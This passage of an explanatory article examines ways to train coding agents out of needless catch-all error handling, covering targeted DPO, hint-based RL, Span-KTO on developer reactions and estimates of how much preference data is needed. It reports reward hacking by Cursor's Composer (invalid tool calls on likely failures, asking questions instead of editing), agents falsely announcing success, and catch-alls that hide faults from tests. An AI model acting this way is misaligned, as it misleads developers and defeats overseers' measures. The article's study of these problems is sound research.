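Correctness is the share of problems that the model solved within five attempts, and the security scores come from a separate benchmark. The other rows give the share of solutions that met the standard, out of those that passed all the tests. The code smell row is the closest to needless error handling, because a code smell is a pattern that may point to a deeper problem.

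Imitation alone produced most of the improvement, and DPO alone did much less. DPO might still work on targeted pairs. These pairs suited it badly because the solutions came from people and other models, and the team paired each smelly solution with a randomly chosen clean one, so the two could differ in almost every way. Yin and colleagues conclude that imitation is enough when a best answer can be verified, and that adding DPO helps when it cannot. For this model, the last column differs from imitation by less than three points in every row, so the evidence for adding DPO is weak.

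### Penalising only the lines that matter

If DPO harms good code because it penalises the whole rejected solution, one remedy is to penalise only the faulty part. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment*, developed Target-DPO to do this. They had GPT-4o write programming tasks, solutions and tests, then debug any solution that failed, for up to five rounds. They used the final working version as the preferred solution and a randomly chosen earlier version as the rejected one. After they removed pairs that differed only in comments, formatting, variable names or similar details, 59,000 pairs remained.

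A program then compared the two versions line by line and marked the lines of the rejected version that had no match in the preferred one. In the DPO loss, Target-DPO replaces the log-ratio for the whole rejected solution with a sum over the set D⁻ of tokens in those lines:

$$K^- = \sum_{i \,\in\, D^-} \log \frac{\pi(y_{l,i} \mid x, y_{l,<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x, y_{l,<i})}$$

Here y_{l,i} is token i of the rejected solution and y_{l,<i} is the tokens before it. The model still learns from the whole preferred solution. For `get_price`, the comparison would have to ignore indentation, or the correct query line would count as changed only because it sits inside the `try` block.

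Wu and colleagues scored the models by the share of problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over nine benchmark results.

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | Target-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct | 45.5% | 45.5% | 48.8% |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | 49.3% | 47.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.9% | 41.1% | 55.3% |

Ordinary DPO made two of these models worse, while Target-DPO improved all three. When the researchers extended Target-DPO's penalty to one or two lines on either side of the fault, CodeQwen's average on a smaller set of tests fell from 69.6% to 64.1%, slightly below its score before training.

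Imitation again did nearly as well as the targeted method. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 62.9% on four groups of tests after fine-tuning on the 59,000 preferred solutions alone, against 65.0% with the targeted method. It averaged about 53% before fine-tuning, so most of the gain came from seeing good code. An important difference from the `get_price` pair is that the rejected versions in these pairs failed their tests.

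Saqib and colleagues studied security flaws, a problem closer to needless error handling because a flaw can sit in one or two lines of a program that does its job and passes ordinary tests. They made 9,987 pairs of Python programs, one secure and one insecure, covering 431 types of weakness. They first fine-tuned each model to explain the security issue and then write the secure program. They then applied a method they call localized preference optimisation, which compares only the tokens that differ between the two programs and trains the model to imitate the rest of the secure one.

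For StarCoder2-7B, they measured the share of generated programs with at least one security issue on a benchmark called Security Eval:

| Training | Programs with a security issue |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Imitation | 31.6% |
| DPO | 31.8% |
| Localized preference optimisation | 11.4% |

When the researchers compared all tokens instead of only those that differed, the share rose to 32.0%, so limiting the comparison to the differing tokens accounts for the extra improvement. The result also held up fairly well on unfamiliar problems. When they removed training examples of every type of weakness found in two of the benchmarks, the share on Security Eval was 16.6%.

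In the same experiment, training without the imitation term reduced the share of insecure programs further, to 8.0%, but the model's score on a general coding benchmark dropped from 38.9% to 27.4%. Some of its output was incoherent or not valid code, which analysis tools can wrongly classify as secure. The researchers also read the errors of models trained on preferences and found that some had added more `try` and `except` blocks to make their code more secure. Preference data aimed at one fault can therefore encourage another, so a developer who uses it to remove catch-alls should check for new faults.

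These three studies suggest that several thousand preference pairs can change a local coding pattern in a small model. None of them targets a habit that a model learned from RL on tests, and the pairs came from tests, analysis tools and GPT-4o rather than human choices. The studies don't show how many human judgements it would take to change a large coding agent.

In the sequence described earlier, preference training comes before RL on tests. If the tests still reward catch-alls, RL could bring back the habit that preference training reduced.

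### Hints instead of pairs

Cursor uses a method that works during RL and does not need pairs. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in 2026, calls it targeted RL with textual feedback. An agent's rollout can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single bad decision may barely change the final reward. The method gives the model a separate signal at the point where the mistake happened:

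1. The model completes a rollout, and the developer identifies a turn in which it behaved badly.
2. The developer inserts a short hint into the text that the model sees just before that turn.
3. The model, with the hint in view, gives a new set of probabilities for what to write. In this role it is the teacher.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the hint, in its role as the student, towards the teacher's. This applies only to that turn, while ordinary RL continues on the whole rollout.

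In Cursor's example, an agent calls a tool that does not exist, gets an error message and carries on. The hint, a reminder that lists the available tools, makes the model less likely to call the wrong tool and more likely to call a valid one. Training then moves the model towards those probabilities even without the hint.

The same approach could apply to `get_price`, with a hint such as "Let database errors reach the calling code." Suppose the model starts a `try` block 60% of the time without this hint and 5% of the time with it. Training would then move the rate without the hint from 60% towards 5%. Unlike the standing instructions in the LessWrong post, the change would become part of the model.

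The method doesn't require anyone to write a better solution or compare two, and it trains only on text the current model wrote. But it can only teach what the model already does when given the hint, so it won't help if the model still writes the catch-all with the hint. A person or an automated process must also find the bad turns and choose suitable hints. A hint that discourages all error handling would harm the backup script, just as badly chosen pairs would.

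Cursor says it applied the method to behaviours ranging from coding style to communication, but does not mention needless error handling. It gives no measured effect for the method. Its benchmark scores are for the finished model, which also trained on harder tasks and 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an outside summary in the newsletter The Batch, adds independent scores for the whole model but does not isolate the effect of the hints either. To measure that effect, Cursor would have to repeat the training run without the hints and compare how often each unwanted behaviour appeared.

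## Using developers' reactions as training data

Someone has to find the bad code before they can build targeted pairs or place hints. Developers who use a coding agent already find some of it as they work. They keep or undo an edit, complain, or ask for the same thing twice. Each reaction is an implicit judgement that a company can collect without asking for ratings.

### What each reaction can miss

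*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts. Across all agents, 59.4% of the code they wrote ended up in a commit (a saved change to the project).

| Reaction | Natural interpretation | What it can miss |
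|---|---|---|
| The user keeps the edit | The code is good | The user may not have read it |
| The user undoes or rewrites it | The code is bad | The user may have changed their mind |
| The user complains | The last response was wrong | Faults that the user fixes silently or has not noticed |
| The user repeats the request | The agent misunderstood | The first request may have been unclear |

A developer's decision to keep an agent's edit is weak evidence that the code is good. When agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code (vibe coding), users kept 65.0% of the agent's code, compared with 55.9% when users and agents both wrote the code. Yet the vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 potential security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for the jointly written commits. Baumann and colleagues note that users may keep more code because it suits them better or because they check it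 less. The two groups may also have worked on different tasks, but rewarding kept code would still have favoured the group that introduced more potential flaws.

Complaints give more detail but are an incomplete record. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to search 20,574 sessions for developers' objections to what an agent had done, and found 16,118. They point out that the chat doesn't show when a developer quietly fixes or discards code, and that small mistakes are especially likely to go unrecorded for this reason. For example, a developer can easily delete a needless `try` block without mentioning it.

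Some developers complain about needless checks. In one example, agents added checks for unusual cases to scripts that handled already validated data, although the developers had asked for minimal code. Tang and colleagues classify the cause as default behaviour overriding an explicit instruction, which they found in only 2.44% of cases. The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of cases, for instance by announcing success too early, and this share grew from February 2025 to April 2026. These cases include only the false reports that developers caught, because a developer who believes a false report has no reason to complain about it.

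### Harm that appears weeks later

*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) calls a failure invisible when the output is wrong but the user does not notice or react. The `get_price` function can easily cause one. If the developer sees the page load and moves on, the log contains an accepted edit and no complaint, even if someone discovers the wrong price a month later.

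Faults in AI-written code can last a long time. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran code analysis tools before and after about 302,600 commits made with AI assistants to find new issues. Of the issues they could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project. Most of the new issues were code smells, many of which may never harm anyone.

A more serious example of theirs comes from an Intel project, where GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. The script failed with an error whenever it reached that line, but more than three weeks passed before a maintainer committed a fix. A function that returns 0 produces no error message, so developers would probably take longer to find it.

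A company could try to recover these late judgements by tracing each bug fix back to the session that produced the faulty line. The records in SWE-chat link sessions to commits and show whether a person or an agent wrote each line. Neither research group used such links to train a model. By the time a bug is fixed, users may also have a newer model with different habits.

### How the Qwen team labelled its engineers' reactions

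In an experiment described in *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team trained a model on developers' reactions to a coding assistant. The data came from records of senior software engineers at the team's own company using the assistant in their daily work. The dataset has 125,528 trajectories (whole conversations, including the agent's actions) and 535,737 labelled rounds, each consisting of one user message and the assistant's full response.

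A model, Qwen-Plus, labeled each message after the first according to whether the user approved of the previous response, objected to it or expressed no opinion. It had to quote the words that supported each label and mark unclear cases "neutral". Neutral messages made up 76.6% of the total, negative ones 20.0% and positive ones 3.5%. The team explains that satisfied users usually just move on to their next request.

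Among the negative messages, 56.6% concerned errors in carrying out the task and 21.1% concerned misunderstandings. The rest concerned omissions, unrequested changes, inefficiency and poor communication. No category is specific to needless error handling. The labelling model's instructions include a complaint about missing error handling, "Shouldn't this handle exceptions?", labelled as negative. Training on such complaints could make `try` blocks more common.

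The labelling model also recorded whether the user's opinion was fair. In one of its example cases, a user glances at a function that will call itself forever and says it looks fine. The correct label is "positive" but "unreasonable", and the instructions warn against using such a case as a good example. This protects against a hidden error only if the labelling model detects the error. If the user says nothing about the code, the label is neutral however bad the code is.

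Late complaints can also penalize the wrong response, because each label applies to the response just before the developer's message. Suppose a developer discovers the zero price six requests after the agent wrote `get_price`. The complaint would count against the sixth response, which may have been good.

The Qwen team reports that users objected in 60.8% of rounds in failed conversations and 7.6% in successful ones, and takes this as confirmation that the labels are accurate. But the same model judged both the rounds and the conversations, so it could have made the same mistakes in both. The team's account of the dataset mentions no human check of the labels. Tang and colleagues show why a human check would help. Their first pass with a model found 29,896 supposed cases, and a second pass rejected almost half of them. Sometimes the model had objected to the agent's behaviour when the developer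 had not. Human experts then judged 93% of a sample of the remaining cases genuine.

### Why giving rejected responses less weight did poorly

The simplest way to use the conversations is to fine-tune a model to imitate every response in them, including those that users rejected. The Qwen team used this as its baseline. It then tried multiplying each token's contribution to the loss by a weight that depended on the user's reaction:

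$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[w(p_t)\,\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

Here p_t is the label of the response that contains token y_t, and w gives the weight for that label. In the main setting, the team used weights of 1.2 for positive responses, 1.0 for neutral ones and 0.8 for negative ones. It also varied the negative weight and measured the average share of tasks solved on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents try to fix problems in real software projects and tests are used to score the fixes.

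| Weight on rejected responses | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1.0 | 41.8% |

Ignoring the rejected responses, by giving them a weight of 0, made the model worse than imitating them in full. The team attributes this to useful material in the rejected responses. An agent may search the right files and run the right tests but then sort a list in the wrong order, and a weight of 0 discards all of that work. This doesn't explain why a weight of 0.5 did even worse. Dropping whole conversations that had failed or that users had abandoned did not help much either.

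Reweighting also cannot train a model to avoid a response. Training on a rejected response with a weight of 0.8 still makes it more likely, only slightly less so than without reweighting, and a weight of 0 just removes the response's effect on training.

### Learning from single judgements with Span-KTO

The Qwen team adapted Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) to push the model away from rejected responses. KTO learns from single outputs marked good or bad, whereas DPO needs two outputs for the same task, and a user normally sees only one. The team's version, Span-KTO, applies a single label to each span of the conversation, which in practice is the agent's whole response to one request.

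The method first measures how much more likely a span S_k has become under the current model than under a frozen reference copy:

$$r_\theta(x, S_k) = \sum_{t \in S_k} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

It then compares this value with z_ref, a running average over recent spans. The loss for one span is:

$$\ell(S_k) = \begin{cases} -\lambda_w\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,S_k) - z_{\mathrm{ref}})\big) & \text{if the label is positive} \\ -\lambda_l\, \sigma\big(-\beta\,(r_\theta(x,S_k) - z_{\mathrm{ref}})\big) & \text{if the label is negative} \end{cases}$$

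Training lowers the loss by raising positive spans above the running average and pushing negative spans below it. The constants λ_w and λ_l set how much each kind counts. The formula does not cover neutral responses, so the model imitates them, which helps it keep its general skills.

The push is strongest when a span is level with the average and weakens as the span moves above or below it. With β = 0.01, the team's best setting, the push drops to about 18% of its maximum once a rejected span is 300 below the average. For a 3,000-token response, that gap means each token has become about 10% less likely, relative to the average. The model is therefore pushed only a little further from a response it has already learned to avoid.

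Like ordinary DPO, Span-KTO penalises the good parts of a rejected response along with the bad. The team found no sign that this hurt overall performance. They tried penalty weights (λ_l) of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, and the largest gave the best scores.

### What Span-KTO improved

Span-KTO beat plain imitation on all five of the team's benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of human-checked tasks, Span-KTO scored 59.8% and imitation 54.2%, while reweighting improved on imitation by only one point. On Aone-bench, the company's internal benchmark, Span-KTO scored 28.1% and imitation 14.8%. On OctoBench, which tests whether agents follow the instructions of the software around them, Span-KTO scored 67.4%, only slightly above reweighting at 67.0%, and imitation scored 62.3%.

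The gain depended on β. Span-KTO averaged 47.8% on the three versions of SWE-bench with β = 0.01 but 43.8% with β = 0.02, slightly below the best result from reweighting. The team also compared the best saved checkpoint from each method, so the scores may be somewhat higher than a developer would get without selecting checkpoints this way.

A model then graded the agents' behaviour on SWE-bench Verified from 0 to 4 in six areas. On tasks that the agents solved, Span-KTO raised the average scores by 0.5% to 6.8%. On unsolved tasks, scores rose by 34.5% for efficiency, 26.5% for communication and 13.9% for avoiding execution errors. The Qwen team concludes that the model wastes less effort when it is stuck and explains its problems more clearly. The two models left different tasks unsolved, so the scores for unsolved tasks compare them on different sets of tasks.

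These results are good evidence that developers' reactions contain useful information, though they come from a company testing its own model with its own engineers' data. They show little about hidden errors, because SWE-bench scores code with tests, which a function like `get_price` can pass, and the behaviour grades do not count needless handlers. To find out whether Span-KTO reduces the habit, the team would have to measure how often the model writes needless handlers before and after training.

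### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor first trained on users' reactions with Tab, its model for suggesting the next edit as a programmer types. The user either accepts a suggestion or does not, so the reward is simple. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give an example with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

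$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward was more complicated but followed the same idea. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This implies that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer that they did not want.

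In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for its coding agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that each cycle has four steps:

1. Users work with the current version of Composer, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training updates the model.
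4. Cursor runs the new version on its benchmarks and releases it if it finds no serious decline.

A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version in training. The rewards are noisy, and the model needs large batches of them to improve.

In a live-user test of different versions of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues do not give the original rates, the number of users or how long an edit had to survive. Like the Qwen team, Cursor was reporting on its own product. The first two measures are also close to what a reward based on users' reactions would encourage.

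### Two ways the model exploited the reward

The first exploit involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid call. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it avoided a negative reward that way.

A likely reason is that training made honest failures less probable but did not directly penalize broken calls, so some of the lost probability went to the broken calls. DPO can similarly move probability to a third answer. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as negative.

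In the second exploit, Composer asked questions instead of editing. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. If a risky edit had an expected reward of −0.2 and a question earned 0, Composer did better by asking. The Tab reward deliberately works the same way, because a programmer loses little when no suggestion appears, but someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug needs the edit.

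Jackson and colleagues say the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it, but do not say what they changed. It is hard to decide how often a model should ask clarifying questions, since some requests are unclear. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, which they consider too few.

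### Are users harder to fool than tests?

Jackson and colleagues argue that when a model cheats in a simulated environment, it gets a higher score, whereas a real user still has a broken program and will object. In their view, every attempted hack then works like a bug report, and a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want.

Neither exploit required fooling a user, however. A broken tool call might well have annoyed the person who received it, but Cursor's software discarded the example before that annoyance could affect training. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe every step from data collection to reward as something a model can learn to exploit. Cursor could see the drop in editing because it changed a number the company was watching. A model that hides more errors might leave the same number unchanged, or even improve it.

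Developers can also miss the fault. Suppose, using invented figures, that one version of `get_price` in ten has the wrong table name. Without error handling, the page crashes the first time the developer opens it, and the developer complains. With the catch-all handler, the page shows a price of 0, and only three in ten developers notice while the session is still open. Plain code then draws complaints 10% of the time and the catch-all 3% of the time, so training on complaints would favour the catch-all unless more than about 7% of developers objected to the handler itself when they saw it.

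Cursor's system has little chance to learn about the fault later. Most interactions are short, and Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Each cycle takes five hours, so a complaint three weeks later could arrive about 100 versions too late. Jackson and colleagues expect that agents will work alone for longer and that users will then judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This should make the feedback more informative, but users may still miss a wrong price on a page that loads normally.

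Developers' reactions may be more useful for finding cases to study. The Qwen dataset contains 9,253 instances in which a user rejected a response, the assistant corrected it and the user accepted the correction. A programmer could search these for needless error handling and turn the matches into targeted preference pairs, but there may be few. Default behaviour caused 2.44% of the problems in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. At the same rate, it would account for about 230 of the 9,253 instances, and only some of those would involve error handling.

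## How much preference data is needed

A search of developers' logs for needless error handling might yield a few hundred targeted pairs. Whether that is enough depends on three quantities:

- how many judgements it takes to learn that people dislike the habit, and how strongly
- how varied the pairs must be before the model recognises the habit in unfamiliar code (coverage)
- how hard training must push to outweigh the test reward (pressure)

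No published study appears to have measured how many human judgements it takes to remove a particular coding habit. We can estimate the number of judgements needed from statistics, and the training pressure needed under ideal conditions from the theory of RL with a reward model. The best evidence on coverage comes from experiments on other behaviours.

### Learning that people dislike the habit

Suppose reviewers compare matched pairs like the two versions of `get_price` and choose the version without the catch-all 75% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between the two versions is the log-odds of that choice:

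$$\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

With n independent judgements and a preference rate p, the standard error of this estimate is:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

If people prefer code without the habit 75% of the time, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 0.16 with 200 pairs. The 95% confidence interval then runs from 0.78 to 1.42, which corresponds to preference rates between 69% and 81%. A developer who only wants to know whether people dislike the habit needs about 30 pairs, enough to distinguish a 75% preference from no preference four times out of five.

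Untargeted pairs are much less efficient. If only 5% of them differ in the habit, the developer needs about 4,000 to get 200 that do, and the other 3,800 give no information about it. At five minutes per pair, an invented but plausible figure, judging 4,000 pairs takes 333 hours, compared with 17 hours for 200.

The saving from targeting depends on how common the habit is. If half of the model's outputs contain a catch-all, 400 random pairs are enough. If 90% do, the developer needs about 1,100, because only 18% of random pairs contain one output with a catch-all and one without. That share falls to 5% when the habit rate is near 3% or 97%.

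This arithmetic assumes that the judgements are independent. Ten judgements on versions of the same task provide less information than ten on different tasks, because the task's peculiarities affect all ten. If judgements on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, then 200 judgements spread evenly over 20 tasks provide about as much information as 54 independent ones.

It also assumes that the two solutions in each pair differ in only one feature. Developers already build such pairs to fix narrow problems. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, describes a round of DPO that restored a model's output format using responses with identical reasoning but different formatting. Untargeted pairs usually differ in more than one feature, so 4,000 is an optimistic figure.

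Reviewers also make mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. If that were true here, an observed preference of 75% would mean a real preference of about 78%, and the log-odds would be 1.25 instead of 1.10.

A more serious problem is that one average can hide opposite preferences. Suppose three quarters of the pairs come from code like the shop's, where reviewers reject the catch-all 95% of the time. The rest come from code like the backup script, where they reject it only 15% of the time. The overall rejection rate is still 75%, but a model that learned only the average would remove error handling from backup scripts too.

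### Covering the code where the habit appears

The figure of 200 also assumes that the relevant feature is specified in advance. In practice, the reward model has to learn from the pairs that the catch-all matters, and then detect the same fault in other forms.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how reward models improve with data. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label pairs of answers to general instructions, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller models did little better than chance, whatever their size. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the final result.

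A catch-all is easier to recognise than general quality, so the threshold for a single habit may be well below 2,000 pairs. The reward models in the experiment were also small by current standards, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The finding about repetition is more likely to carry over, which would mean that a developer with 200 pairs cannot make up for missing variety by training on them for longer.

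A small experiment on sonnet writing gives weak evidence for the same point. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained models on several sets of DPO pairs and scored how much their output overlapped with reference text. The differences were all tiny. A set of 65 pairs raised the score by 0.28 points and a set of 97 raised it by 0.19. A set of 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts gave no gain, and the best checkpoint was the one before DPO began.

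Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show mathematically how coverage limits what preference data can achieve. In their simplified model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons are available. The policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from the original model. The average gain Δ in true reward then cannot exceed:

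$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The share of possible responses that are relevant to a given task is p. The bound depends on the data only through the product pM, so 100,000 comparisons of which 1% are relevant give the same bound as 1,000 that are all relevant. The bound also rises slowly with pM. If K is not the limit, increasing pM from 200 to 4,000 raises the bound by only 22%.

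The researchers then tested the predicted growth by training reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. They used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the number of prompts ranged from 2 to 1,000. Each reward model then chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. The peak gain rose almost linearly with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. On the fitted curve, going from 6,000 to 60,000 comparisons adds 87% as much gain as going from 600 to 6,000. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

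These results concern general quality, which can always improve a little, whereas there is nothing left to gain on a habit once the model stops writing needless catch-alls. Aouad and colleagues also used no human judges and did not train a policy. Their work supports spending a limited budget on many different tasks, but it does not show how many are needed to remove a habit.

A developer can plan for coverage by listing the forms of the habit. *AP2O-Coder* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for programs that fail. It sorted failures by error type, ran DPO on one type at a time, and periodically tested the model to add more examples of the errors it still made. CodeLlama-34B's score on one set of Python problems rose from 46.2% to 49.6% with this method, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 45.2%. The Python interpreter identified the error types, but it would not flag a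 catch-all exception handler, because that code runs without an error. A developer would need a separate program to find handlers that return a constant, default values in dictionary lookups, and similar patterns.

Suppose the developer lists ten forms of made-up default and five kinds of project, and wants 50 pairs for each combination, or 2,500 pairs in total. With 50 pairs, the standard error for one combination is 0.33 in log-odds, which is small enough to tell a 75% preference from indifference. Answering a question that takes 200 judgements in one setting can therefore take thousands across many settings.

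### Outweighing the test reward

For a habit that costs Δr in reward, the exact solution described earlier for training through a reward model gives:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{-\Delta r/\beta}$$

Suppose the model writes a catch-all in 90% of its outputs and the developer wants 5%. The odds must fall from 9:1 to 1:19, a factor of 171, so the exponent Δr/β must be ln 171, or about 5.1. The reward difference from the reviewers' choices is 1.10, so β must be about 0.21.

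More judgements make the estimated reward difference of 1.10 more precise but no larger, so they do not increase this pressure. With 200 pairs and β fixed at this value, the 95% interval for the reward difference corresponds to final habit rates of 1–19%. With 2,000 pairs, the range narrows to 3–8%.

A lower β would increase the pressure from the reward model, but it would also amplify the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives code without comments an extra 0.3 in reward. At β = 0.21, training would multiply the odds of leaving out comments by about four. Better data reduce such mistakes and so allow a lower β.

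The change is fairly small. If the model changes only how often it writes one catch-all, going from 90% to 5% requires a KL divergence of about 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Choosing the best of 1,000 answers, as Gao and colleagues did in some experiments, produces a divergence of about 6 nats. They point out that a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with little KL divergence. However, the divergence grows with the length of the program, and ten independent places for a catch-all would bring it to about 20 nats.

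Real training can reduce the habit less than the formula predicts for several reasons, of which the most important may be that the reward model fails to detect the habit in some code. If it detects catch-alls in 80% of tasks and the rate there falls to 5%, but stays at 90% in the rest, the overall rate is 22%. Even unlimited training pressure could not bring it below 18%, because the rate in the undetected tasks would not change.

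The test reward may still favour the habit. Suppose the model controls only whether to add a catch-all, and passing the tests is worth 10 on the same scale as the preference reward. The three-point advantage in pass rate from the earlier example is then worth 0.3. This reduces the reward difference from 1.10 to 0.80 and raises the final habit rate from 5% to about 18%.

If RL on tests follows the preference training, it could also bring the habit back. At the earlier example's rate of 0.1% per update, about 5,100 updates would undo a 171-fold reduction. All these figures are calculated from invented inputs, but they illustrate why a correction may need repeating, however many judgements went into it.

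### When more optimisation makes the code worse

Increasing the pressure eventually causes over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality that people care about falls. Gao and colleagues tracked both scores as they optimised against their smaller reward models. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these formulas:

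$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

Best-of-n selection keeps whichever of n answers the reward model scores highest. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. With a larger b, the gold score peaks at a lower KL divergence. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n would peak at a KL divergence of 4 and return to its starting value at 16.

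For `get_price`, the decline could begin once the model has removed the obvious catch-alls and starts producing forms of the habit that the reward model doesn't detect. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. A KL penalty acted much like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. On this evidence, a stronger penalty can limit the damage from a poor reward model but cannot replace better data.

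Aouad and colleagues suggest that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of pM. A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

A reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices on a test set can be a misleading guide to whether it has enough preference data, as work on story writing shows. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained judging models on about 21,800 pairs of stories labelled by a larger judge, then used them to train writing models. One judge with 4 billion parameters, which reasoned before giving its verdict, improved from 60.0% agreement with the larger judge to 83.2%. The writing model trained with it rose to an Elo rating of 803 (the system used to rank chess players), then fell to 501 by step 460. A writing model trained with the original, less accurate judge was at 542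 at the same step.

Judges that gave a verdict without reasoning were less accurate on fixed pairs at every size, yet training with them produced models that wrote better stories in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two types of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The ratings came from the larger judge, which agreed with readers' votes on 79% of story pairs and may have misjudged the later stories. Even so, a coding team should decide whether it has enough preference pairs by counting how often the habit appears in the trained model's output, not just by checking the reward model's accuracy.

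### Amounts measured for other behaviours

The earliest results suggest that preference training needs little data. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. With 700 judgements, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. With 900, a robot learned to do backflips, a task that had no scoring rule. The Atari games took 5,500 judgements, with mixed results.

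People needed only three to five seconds for each choice. If each code comparison took five minutes, 5,500 of them would take about 460 hours. The agents learned from scratch, with no other reward competing with human feedback, so 900 judgements is a poor guide to how many would be needed to remove an established habit.

When the researchers collected all the judgements at the start of these experiments, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. This finding is more likely to transfer to coding models, so several rounds of fresh pairs should work better than one large batch.

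*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such collection can reduce the number of judgements needed. The researchers trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, updated it after every 64 judgements, and used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which pairs of answers to judge. Fewer than 20,000 judgements matched the result of 200,000 collected on the starting model's answers. The researchers extrapolate that a million would match a billion. A simulation based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made the judgements, and the results were measured by how often it preferred the new model's answers overall.

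This tenfold reduction may overlap with the twentyfold reduction from targeting, because both come from skipping uninformative pairs. Using both may therefore reduce the data needed by less than a factor of 200.

Small amounts of fine-tuning can reverse some faults. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers started with a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The paper gives the total as 120 samples, but 35 steps of four make 140.

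Correct health advice suppressed the broad problem almost as well, leaving 0.5% after the same number of steps. But the model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code afterwards than the one trained on secure code. This is a reason to collect preference pairs that show the habit itself rather than examples from another field.

Habits learned over a long RL run would probably take longer to repair. The fault here came from a brief round of fine-tuning, and no reward kept reinforcing it. The repair also used examples to imitate, not preference data. The paper warns that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misbehaviour.

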